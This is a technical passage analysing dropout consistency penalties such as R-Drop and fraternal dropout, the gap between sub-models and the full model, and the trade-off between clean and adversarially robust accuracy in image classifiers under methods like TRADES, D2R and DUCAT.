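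Students do not inherit some of their teachers' other weaknesses. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 1.2% on the first 500 test images, while its student had 64.4%, because the student's own training loss made its robustness provable. Students also don't seem to inherit a teacher's specific errors. Li and colleagues attacked their ResNet-18 student with images built to fool other robust networks. The student classified 66.94% correctly when the images were built against a wide residual network, the teacher's architecture, and 66.60% when they were built against a VGG-19, an older and unrelated design. If the student had copied the teacher's errors, the first attack should have lowered its accuracy more.

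## Whether agreement between sub-models closes the gap

R-Drop, fraternal dropout and LR-Drop train only the sub-models, but the full model makes the predictions at test time. The argument that these methods close the inference gap has three steps:

1. The penalty makes the sub-models give nearly the same output for the same input.
2. The full model resembles the sub-models.
3. The full model therefore gives nearly the same output as they do.

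The penalty enforces the first step directly, at least on the training examples. The second step is an assumption about the full model, which training never runs. With a keep probability of one half, each mask entry is 0 or 2 in a sub-model and 1 in the full model. If dropout acts on two units, the masks of the four sub-models sit at the corners of a square and the full model's mask sits at its centre. With 100 units, every sub-model's mask is a distance of 10 from the full model's, while the masks of two random sub-models are typically about 14 apart. The assumption is plausible because the full model is closer to each sub-model than most sub-models are to one another, but the full model's output can still differ from theirs even if they all agree.

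Żołna and colleagues proved that the fraternal penalty is at most four times the sampled ELD penalty, so sub-models that are close to the full model must be close to one another. This does not help the three-step argument, which requires the converse, that sub-models close to one another are also close to the full model.

### Proposition 2.1

Liang and colleagues offer a proof for a simple case, a classifier with no hidden layers, $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(w^Tx))$, where Norm stands for a normalisation. Suppose that the KL divergence between two random sub-models, averaged over masks and training examples, is at most $\epsilon$. Their Proposition 2.1 then states that

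$$\big|\mathcal{L}(w)-\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathcal{L}(w,\xi)]\big|\le c\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is the full model's loss and $\mathcal{L}(w,\xi)$ is the loss under mask $\xi$. The proposition therefore bounds the difference in loss and not the inference gap itself. For one input with scores $a=w^Tx$, the proof runs as follows:

1. The loss changes by at most $c_1$ times the change in the scores. Dropout changes the scores from $a$ to $\frac{1}{p}\,a\odot\xi$, and the average size of this change is proportional to $(1-p)\|a\|$.
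2. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most $\epsilon$ limits the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) to $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$.
3. If the softmax has an inverse that stretches distances by at most $c_2$, sub-models with similar probabilities also have similar scores.
4. The average difference between two sub-models' scores is also proportional to $(1-p)\|a\|$, so $\|a\|\le\frac{c_2}{1-p}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$.
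5. Putting this limit into step 1 gives the result, with $c=c_1c_2/\sqrt{2}$.

(If distances are sums of absolute differences, step 1 should have a factor of 2 that the paper leaves out. This doubles $c$ and changes nothing else.)

| Assumption | Role in the proof | In a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Leaves no hidden layer between the input and the scores | False |
| Masks on the scores | Ties disagreement to the size of the scores | False, because dropout acts on hidden units |
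| Normalised weights | Meant to make the softmax invertible | Usually false |
| Softmax with a Lipschitz inverse (one with limited stretch) | Turns similar probabilities into similar scores | True only with one score fixed and the others bounded |

The last two assumptions cause problems even in the linear case. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so it has no inverse. Normalising the scores does not fix this, because (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7) have the same length and both give two classes equal probability. Fixing one class's score at 0 makes the softmax invertible, but the inverse is very steep for confident predictions. With two classes, its slope is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 1,000 at 0.999, so $c$ can be very large.

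If the masks are on the scores, step 4 implies that the sub-models can agree only when all the scores are close to zero, which means the classifier has almost no preference between classes. Suppose the score for "cat" is $a$ in the full model and $2a$ or 0 in the sub-models, and the score for "dog" is 0. An average KL divergence of 0.002 then requires $a$ to be about 0.09, so the full model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.52.

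The sub-models of a real network can both agree and be confident, because many hidden units each contribute a small part of the score. If 100 units each add 0.05 to the score for "cat", the full model has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.993. With half the units dropped, most sub-models score between 4 and 6, and the average KL divergence is again about 0.002. The proof of Proposition 2.1 does not cover this network.

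### A better bound for the last layer

A stronger result holds when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, as in the cat-and-dog network. It is not in the R-Drop paper, but it follows from a short calculation. Let $A(z)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For two sub-models with scores $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\|P_2)=A(z_2)-A(z_1)-P_1\cdot(z_2-z_1)$$

The scores are weighted sums of the masked units, so their average over masks equals the full model's scores, $\bar z$. Averaging over the second mask therefore turns $z_2$ into $\bar z$ in the last term. Adding and subtracting $A(\bar z)$ and then averaging over the first mask gives

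$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\|P_2)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathcal{L}(w,\xi)]-\mathcal{L}(w)}_{\text{difference in loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\xi\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\xi\|\bar P)}_{\text{distance to the full model}}$$

where $\bar P$ is the full model's output. Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the left side is at most $\epsilon$, each of them is too. This bound needs no constant, no normalised weights and no inverse of the softmax. By Pinsker's inequality, it also limits the inference gap to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. In the cat-and-dog network with two hidden units, whose sub-models give "cat" a score of 3, 2, 1 or 0, the average KL divergence between sub-models is 0.188, of which the difference in loss and the distance to the full model each make up 0.094. In the network with 100 units, where the average is only about 0.002, each makes up about 0.001.

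R-Drop's penalty controls the gap when dropout is applied to the last hidden layer. The second step of the argument always holds there because the full model's scores are exactly the average of the sub-models' scores. A nonlinear layer above the dropout removes this guarantee.

### Sub-models that agree while the full model differs

One such layer is enough to break the argument. Suppose a unit has an output of 1 and a keep probability of one half, so that its value $z$ after dropout is 0 or 2 in the sub-models and 1 in the full model. Three ReLUs in the next layer compute

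$$g(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2)$$

The graph of $g$ is a tent that rises from 0 at $z=0$ to 1 at $z=1$ and returns to 0 at $z=2$.

| Network | $z$ | Outputs of the three ReLUs | $g(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-model, unit dropped | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Sub-model, unit kept | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| Full model | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The sub-models agree perfectly, so the mask variance and the fraternal penalty are both zero, but the inference gap is 1. The inequality of Żołna and colleagues therefore cannot be reversed, whatever constant factor is used.

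In a classifier, a gap like this can reverse the decision. If the score for "cat" is $4g(z)$ and the score for "dog" is 2, every sub-model gives "dog" a probability of 0.88, while the full model gives "cat" 0.88. On a photograph of a dog, R-Drop's KL term is zero and both cross-entropy losses are low, but the full model is wrong. The example doesn't depend on the unit's output being exactly 1. For any output $x$ from 1 up to 2, both sub-models have $g=0$, while the full model has $g=2-x$.

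The ELD penalty is positive here because it includes the full model's output. Both sub-models are a distance of 1 from the full model, so the sampled penalty is 1, all of which comes from the squared gap. The gap is half the size of the weight on the second ReLU. A training step of 0.1 times the penalty's gradient narrows the gap by moving that weight from −2 to −1.9, whether or not gradients flow through the full model. The fraternal penalty has a gradient of zero, so it leaves the weight unchanged. LR-Drop's hidden-state term would be positive if it covered the ReLU layer, because the ReLU outputs differ between the two sub-models.

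### Why trained networks may behave better

This constructed example relies on a single unit carrying the whole signal. If $z$ is instead the average of 100 units, each with an output of 1 and its own mask, most sub-models have a $z$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Their average output is then 0.92, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.08. For these sub-models to agree and still leave a gap of 1, the tent would have to be roughly ten times narrower, and so about ten times steeper.

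Defenders of R-Drop can reasonably argue that trained networks seldom contain such spikes. Ma and colleagues' theorem for deep networks supports this argument by bounding the gap in terms of each layer's departure from linearity, its mask variance and how much it amplifies small changes in its input. Weight penalties and max-norm constraints tend to keep that amplification small.

R-Drop's penalty does not limit the stretch factor, though, and the theorem uses the mask variance of every layer, not just the output. In the tent example, the hidden layer varies from mask to mask, but the output weights cancel that variation exactly. A large gap under R-Drop is therefore unlikely given the smoothness argument, but still possible.

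*Adaptive Dropout* (2025) also provides some evidence that mismatches build up with depth in practice. It studies image super-resolution, in which a network produces a sharper version of a low-resolution image, and finds that when dropout acts on the intermediate layers, an inconsistency between training and testing accumulates from layer to layer. The paper analyses this as a shift in variance, because scaling by $1/p$ keeps a unit's average activation the same in training and at test time, but not its variance.

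*Adaptive Dropout* reduces the gap by weakening the noise, without comparing outputs. It takes a weighted average of the features before and after dropout, with weights $w$ and $1-w$, which multiplies the variance shift by $(1-w)^2$. With $w=0.5$, the tent's input becomes 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 0 or 2. Both sub-models then output 0.5, which halves the gap, although the fraternal penalty is zero with or without the averaging.

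### Measuring the gap with sampled masks

Researchers can measure the gap in a trained network by running the same input under many random masks, averaging the outputs and comparing the average with the full model's output.

The result depends on whether the sub-models' scores or their probabilities are averaged. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) compares several choices for LSTMs. Averaging before or after the final projection made no visible difference, and averaging the softmax probabilities was slightly better only for bidirectional networks. Letting each sub-model vote for one class worked best when there were many more masks than classes, so it is no use for language modelling with 50 masks and thousands of possible words.

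Recurrent networks pose a further problem when they generate text. Żołna and colleagues give an example in which "I" is the likeliest first word, at 40%, because "he" and "she" have 30% each, while "is" is the likeliest second word. Choosing the best word at each position from the averaged probabilities produces "I is". Averaging can still score an existing text, however, which is how they obtained their Penn Treebank figures:

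| Prediction from | Test perplexity | Cross-entropy per word above the full model |
|---|---|---|
| One random mask | 89.2 | 0.42 |
| Average of 10 masks | 63.7 | 0.08 |
| Average of 50 masks | 62.1 | 0.05 |
| Full model | 58.8 | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the perplexities. Its first entry, 0.42, is the difference between a typical sub-model's loss and the full model's, which Proposition 2.1 bounds. It is about eight times the difference for the 50-mask average, so the average prediction can be much closer to the full model's than a typical sub-model's loss suggests. If the excess due to sampling is inversely proportional to the number of masks, an average over all masks would have a perplexity of about 61.7. Most of the difference from 58.8 would remain, so this network probably had a real inference gap.

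All of these figures come from a network with ordinary dropout. For fraternal dropout, Żołna and colleagues report only the full model's perplexity, 58.0. Their table does not include a result for the trained network under 50 masks, which would have shown whether the penalty had closed the gap between the average and the full model.

Liang and colleagues do not report the gap either. Their closest test averages the weights of the full network, with all units on, saved at six points in one training run. This raised the ordinary Transformer's BLEU score from 34.78 to 35.44, but R-Drop's only from 37.25 to 37.31, so R-Drop has little to gain from this kind of averaging. However, the test does not involve dropout masks.

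The gap also has to be measured directly rather than inferred from accuracy. When Ma and colleagues strengthened the ELD penalty, the estimated gap kept shrinking even after the error rate began to rise. These estimates remain the best direct evidence that a consistency penalty narrows the gap, but they come from ELD, which includes the full model in training.

### Penalising the worst mask

Adversarial dropout also compares a sub-model with the full model, but it looks for the sub-model that differs most. The word "adversarial" refers here to the choice of mask, and the inputs stay unaltered. Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply one mask at every time step and choose it as follows:

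1. Start from the full model and, if no other source of randomness is present, flip one random mask entry. Without some difference between the two outputs, the gradient in the next step would be zero.
2. Treat the mask entries as continuous numbers and compute how strongly each one affects the distance between the two outputs.
3. Flip the most influential entries until the mask reaches a preset limit, between 3% and 6% of the units.
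4. Add the distance between the resulting sub-model and the full model to the training loss.

A more careful version flips the entries in two rounds and recomputes their influence in between.

If even the worst sub-model is close to the full model, every sub-model is, and so is their average. This argument does not assume that the full model resembles the sub-models. Park and colleagues accordingly prove that their penalty is at least as large as the ELD penalty, but only for masks within the preset limit. In one experiment that limit is 3 dropped units out of 100, whereas ordinary dropout drops 10 on average, so the guarantee covers fewer than 1% of its random masks. The search for the worst mask is also approximate and can miss it.

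The table gives test error rates in percent. In the first two tasks, an LSTM reads handwritten digits one pixel at a time, either in order or shuffled. The other two tasks are to classify film reviews (IMDB) and product reviews (Elec) as positive or negative.

| Training | Digits in order | Digits shuffled | IMDB | Elec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, same mask at every step | 0.72 | 5.22 | 7.04 | 6.11 |
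| ELD | – | – | 6.36 | 5.73 |
| Fraternal dropout | 0.72 | 5.12 | 6.35 | 5.79 |
| Adversarial dropout, one round | 0.71 | 5.05 | 6.16 | 5.62 |
| Adversarial dropout, two rounds | 0.64 | 5.03 | 6.01 | 5.60 |

Adversarial dropout did best on all four tasks, though only its lead on IMDB is large compared with the variation between runs. Its perplexity was also slightly lower than the published figures for fraternal dropout on the Penn Treebank (56.4 against 56.8) and WikiText-2 (63.4 against 64.1).

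ELD and fraternal dropout tied on the reviews. Both penalties used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, so this version of fraternal dropout is very close to R-Drop. ELD brings the full model into the comparison, but this gave no clear gain in accuracy. Either agreement between sub-models had already made the gap small, or the remaining gap did little harm.

Park and colleagues came close to finding out which. On the digit task, they drew 500 random masks and 500 adversarial ones and measured the accuracy of each sub-model. Compared with ordinary dropout, fraternal dropout made the random sub-models more accurate and their accuracy less variable, and it improved the adversarially chosen ones. Adversarial dropout improved both groups further. But these accuracies describe separate sub-models, and the full model could still differ from all of them, as in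 the tent example. Comparing the average output of the 500 random sub-models with the full model's output would have measured the gap under each penalty.

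## Why clean accuracy and robust accuracy pull apart

Fraternal dropout, R-Drop and adversarial dropout all raised clean accuracy. Robust accuracy does not necessarily rise with it, and methods that raise robust accuracy often lower clean accuracy. A single training method has this trade-off wherever a change in its settings raises one accuracy and lowers the other.

A published result is therefore one point on a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training that also disturbs the network's weights, has different published results on CIFAR-10. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists 85.17% clean accuracy and 47.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. The *Robust Alignment* comparison by Wang and colleagues lists 81.11% and 50.09% with a close variant of that network.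 Neither pair is better on both measures. GAIRAT, another method in the first list, reached 83.22% and 33.35%, which is worse than AWP on both measures in that list rather than a trade-off between them.

The trade-off has three main explanations, and more than one can be true. The conflict may be inherent in the data, so that no classifier can do well on both measures. The training set may be too small to learn robustness from, in which case more examples would help. Or the training method may cause the conflict, and a better one could raise both accuracies with the same data.

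### An example with a built-in conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known case for an inherent conflict between clean and robust accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Their synthetic dataset, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues describe in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), has two classes, +1 and −1. One feature equals the class label but occasionally has the wrong sign. Each of the many other features follows a normal distribution with a slightly positive mean for one class and a slightly negative mean for the other.

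Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time and there are 900 weak features with means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because averaging cuts the standard deviation to 1/30.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.2. The means of the weak features move from 0.1 to −0.1, so their average almost always has the wrong sign. The first feature only drops from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign intact. A classifier can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying the first feature by a weight $w$, adding the average of the weak features and taking the sign of the total:

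| Weight on the first feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak features only) | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.10 | 97.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.15 | 95.3 | 68.9 |
| 0.20 | 95.0 | 91.6 |
| First feature only | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Every other classifier faces this conflict too. By shifting only the weak features, the attacker can give them exactly the distribution they have in unaltered examples of the other class. An attacked example with a correct first feature then looks like an unaltered example of the other class with a wrong first feature. A classifier that labels the attacked example correctly must therefore mislabel the unaltered one.

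Examples with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data. If the clean error is 1%, the classifier misclassifies at most a fifth of them, so it gets at most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct first feature right. In general, if the first feature is right with probability $p$, clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $A$ satisfy

$$A \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-C)$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise this limit, because it applies to every classifier.

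The argument holds only if the attacker can change each feature by at least twice the mean of a weak feature. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.02, the average of the weak features would still give the right label 99.2% of the time.

### Whether real images overlap

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap the way the classes in this example do. After setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images, they measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

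| Dataset | Attack limit | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Closest training pair ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of 255 levels in some pixel value, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8. Because 54 is more than twice 8, the attacker cannot turn two such images into the same picture.

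If all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any change smaller than $r$. Yang and colleagues construct one that measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least $2r$ from the dogs. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the cats and more than $r$ from the dogs.

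This is a good answer to the claim that the benchmarks force a trade-off, but it does not show that a network can learn such a classifier. The construction needs every possible image of a cat or dog, not just the training images. Separation is also easy with 3,072 pixel values. Among 50,000 images of random noise, the closest two would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart. If we labelled those images by coin toss, a perfect and robust classifier would exist for that sample too, but no training method could predict the labels of new images.

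### What too little data can do

Robustness can require more training examples than clean accuracy even when the two do not conflict. Yang and colleagues cite a linear example by Schmidt and colleagues. In a similar example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other and a standard deviation of 5. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. The classifier reverses the signs of the second class's training examples, then uses the average of all the examples as its weights.

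| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 100.0 | 29 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

Every weight would be 1 with unlimited data, but weights learned from few examples are very noisy. This noise mostly cancels out on unaltered inputs. An attacker can push each feature in the direction that hurts most, so the damage is proportional to the total size of the weights.

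Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analyse linear classifiers in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. Under L-infinity attacks, the error that the attack adds depends on the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. They find that penalising the sum of the absolute weights can improve both robustness and accuracy compared with other penalties. When data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack grows stronger.

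Scarce data therefore explain why robust accuracy lags behind clean accuracy, but not why clean accuracy falls, since it never does in the 10,000-feature example. For the trade-off to occur, adversarial training must also make the network generalise worse on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues measured such an effect on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network reached 99.84% clean accuracy and 93.45% accuracy under PGD on the training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. Since the network achieved both kinds of accuracy on the training images, the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones.

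### TRADES and its weight

In 2019 Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training method with an explicit setting for the trade-off, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It starts from a split of the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly until the attack changes its answer. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes.

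The two errors are counts of images, which training cannot minimise directly, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y\mid x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the original image. The second is a consistency regulariser that compares the outputs for the original and altered images. TRADES searches for the altered image that maximises the KL divergence between these outputs.

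The weight $\beta$ determines how much clean confidence the network should give up for stability. Consider two networks looking at the same photograph of a cat:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", original image | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Probability of "cat", altered image | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| TRADES loss, $\beta=1$ | 0.58 | 0.60 |
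| TRADES loss, $\beta=6$ | 3.24 | 0.61 |

At $\beta=1$ the loss is slightly lower for the confident network, which the attack fools, but at $\beta=6$ it is far lower for the less confident one, which stays correct under attack. Less confident predictions can reduce clean accuracy, because the network may classify a less typical photograph of a cat as "dog" even without an attack.

The KL term does not use the label, so it also stabilises wrong answers. A later method, MART, separately handles the images that the network misclassifies.

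Yang and colleagues trained models with TRADES at three regularisation weights. The percentages below are calculated from their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under ten-step PGD. Boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.19 | 93.81 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial training | 16.49 | 40.00 | 56.49 |
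| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 15.04 | 41.30 | 56.34 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 14.45 | 38.92 | 53.37 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 15.54 | 35.88 | 51.42 |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 reduced both errors, so there was no trade-off in that range. From 3 to 6, natural error rose by 1.1 points and boundary error fell by 3.0 points. On Restricted ImageNet, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robustness.

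The size of the network also matters. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.26% to 97.54% and its robust accuracy from 96.60% to 93.68%. In a larger network, the same increase left clean accuracy at 99.6% and raised robust accuracy from 98.10% to 98.73%. Both networks used the same images, so the small network's loss of accuracy was not inherent in the data.

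### Adding dropout to robust training

If robust training generalises badly, a method that reduces overfitting should help. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary dropout, without a penalty for disagreement between masks, at a drop rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Robust self-training (RST), used here with labelled data only, minimises a weighted sum of the losses on original and altered images. Each cell gives test accuracy in percent without dropout, then with it.

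| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN under PGD | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85 → 96.66 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 93.81 → 93.87 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 91.68 → 93.05 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 83.51 → 85.20 | 43.51 → 43.07 |
| RST | 92.39 → 95.19 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 41.75 → 40.24 |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 91.85 → 94.10 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 46.63 → 49.01 |
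| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 91.83 → 93.46 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 48.58 → 52.32 |

Dropout gave no robustness to networks with ordinary training. Combined with robust training, it raised both clean and robust accuracy on SVHN with every method. On CIFAR-10, it raised both only with TRADES. With adversarial training and RST, it raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

The TRADES results are the best evidence here that the training method partly causes the trade-off. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy with dropout at $\beta=3$ than without it at $\beta=6$. The data and the loss function were the same, so the trade-off curve without dropout was not a limit set by the images.

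Dropout narrows the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, as Yang and colleagues emphasise, but the gap can narrow because training accuracy falls. For TRADES at $\beta=6$ on CIFAR-10, dropout lowered robust training accuracy from 91.2% to 78.8% and raised robust test accuracy by 3.7 points. With RST, the gap shrank by 10.5 points even though robust test accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

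They also write that dropout makes all the methods smoother, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output less. But in their CIFAR-10 measurements, the ratio of output change to input change rose with dropout from 26 to 32 for adversarial training and from 24 to 34 for RST. It fell only for TRADES and, slightly, for ordinary training.

The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because Yang and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack. They used ten-step PGD and a second gradient attack, which led to similar conclusions. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), switching from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 55.9% to 53.4% for TRADES and from 58.74% to 40.30% for GAIRAT. Part of the 3.7-point gain from dropout could also disappear under AutoAttack.

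### The exchange rate in D2R

D2R has a weight much like the one in TRADES, and Liu and colleagues measured its effect with AutoAttack. They train a large target network, a WideResNet-34-10, together with a small guide network. The guide sees the original image, like the clean teacher that Takahashi and colleagues add in distillation, but it keeps learning alongside the target. The loss has four parts:

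1. The guide's cross-entropy on the original image.
2. The squared distance between the guide's scores on the original image and the target's scores on the altered one.
3. The KL divergence between the same two outputs, with weight $\alpha$.
4. The absolute difference between the two directions of the KL divergence when both networks see the original image, with weight $\beta$.

(The fourth part is an odd measure of agreement. It is zero whenever the two directions are equal, even if one network gives "cat" 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2.)

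| Setting | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | 88.35 | 53.85 | 52.80 |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | 88.14 | 53.75 | 51.69 |
| $\alpha=20$, $\beta=1$ | 86.48 | 55.74 | 53.52 |
| $\alpha=30$, $\beta=1$ | 85.87 | 56.50 | 53.87 |
| $\alpha=30$, $\beta=20$ | 86.00 | 56.60 | 54.04 |

With $\beta$ held at 1, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 30 lowers clean accuracy by 2.48 points and raises AutoAttack accuracy by 1.07 points, so 2.3 points of clean accuracy are lost for each point of robust accuracy gained. Between the rows with $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=30$, clean accuracy falls from about 88% to 86% and AutoAttack accuracy rises from about 52% to 54%, but $\beta$ also changes, so these differences can't be attributed to $\alpha$ alone. Liu and colleagues write that both accuracies increase with $\alpha$, but clean accuracy falls in their table.

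Under PGD, the same change appears to raise robust accuracy by 2.65 points, which would mean losing less than one point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. The two settings have almost equal harmonic means (66.1 at $\alpha=0$ and 66.2 at $\alpha=30$).

Other changes to D2R improved robust accuracy with less loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 20 at $\alpha=30$ increased both accuracies by less than 0.2 points each. Using the guide to help generate the altered images then brought clean accuracy to 85.68% and robust accuracy to 54.65%, a loss of half a point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. These differences are small, and the table doesn't include variation between runs.

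Papers from 2026 still treat some loss of clean accuracy as normal. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained 4.99 points on the paper's ensemble measure of robustness, with what it calls a modest decrease in clean accuracy. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this loss to training methods. They argue that many methods gain robustness by restricting the network's flexibility, through strong regularisation or reduced capacity, and that this harms clean accuracy.

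### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained four networks with different robust methods and found that they mostly failed on the same images. For more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. They infer that the usual training objective is too strict, and they tried to reduce the trade-off by no longer requiring a network to put an image and its altered copy in the same class. A lack of capacity could also explain the shared failures, since Lee and Chung found far fewer of them with a larger network.

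DUCAT gives every class a dummy partner, so a network for CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs. For an original picture of a cat, the training target puts most of the probability on "cat" and the rest on "dummy cat". For an altered picture, it puts most on "dummy cat". At test time, the system converts a prediction of "dummy cat" back to "cat". Splitting the target matters because a network trained with all the probability on one class did very well under ten-step PGD but very badly under AutoAttack.

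In the original tests, adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 11.9. But AutoAttack is designed only to push an image out of its true class, and the easiest change is often into the dummy partner, which the system converts back to the right answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore attacked both classes at once in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. The next table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the original ones.

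| Base method | Clean, without → with DUCAT | AutoAttack, without → with DUCAT | DUCAT under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.92 → 88.81 | 46.74 → 58.61 | 29.52 |
| MART | 77.93 → 80.65 | 46.70 → 50.18 | 39.83 |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42 → 89.51 | 47.72 → 57.18 | 31.32 |

In all three cases, robust accuracy with dummy classes is lower under the new attack than the base method's accuracy under AutoAttack. For standard adversarial training, the harmonic mean falls from 59.8 without DUCAT to 44.3 with it. DUCAT thus gained clean accuracy at a high price in robustness, which AutoAttack failed to detect. (Wang, Liu and colleagues also added DUCAT to TRADES, where it lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.6.)

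### The best pair on CIFAR-10

Larger networks have raised both accuracies well above these figures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The most robust is MeanSparse, built on a WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit, a harmonic mean of 83.4. The published network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

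The 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so a newer one may be better. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy on the list at 95.23%, ahead of MeanSparse.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the most impressive recent advances in robustness to methods that add training images or generate artificial ones. They estimate that without these methods, the best robust accuracy has risen by about one point a year since 2018. This supports the view that scarce data cause part of the problem.

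Robust models still lose some clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points above MeanSparse, though that difference may partly reflect a better architecture. Bunzel also compared 41 of the robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on average and at least 2.2 points lower in every case.

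## Whether stability under dropout gives stability under attack

Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations for every update. ELD, fraternal dropout and R-Drop train on ordinary inputs only, so any robustness they provided would take less computation. The hope is that if a network gives the same output when some of its units are dropped, it does not depend heavily on any of them, so small changes to its input should also have little effect.

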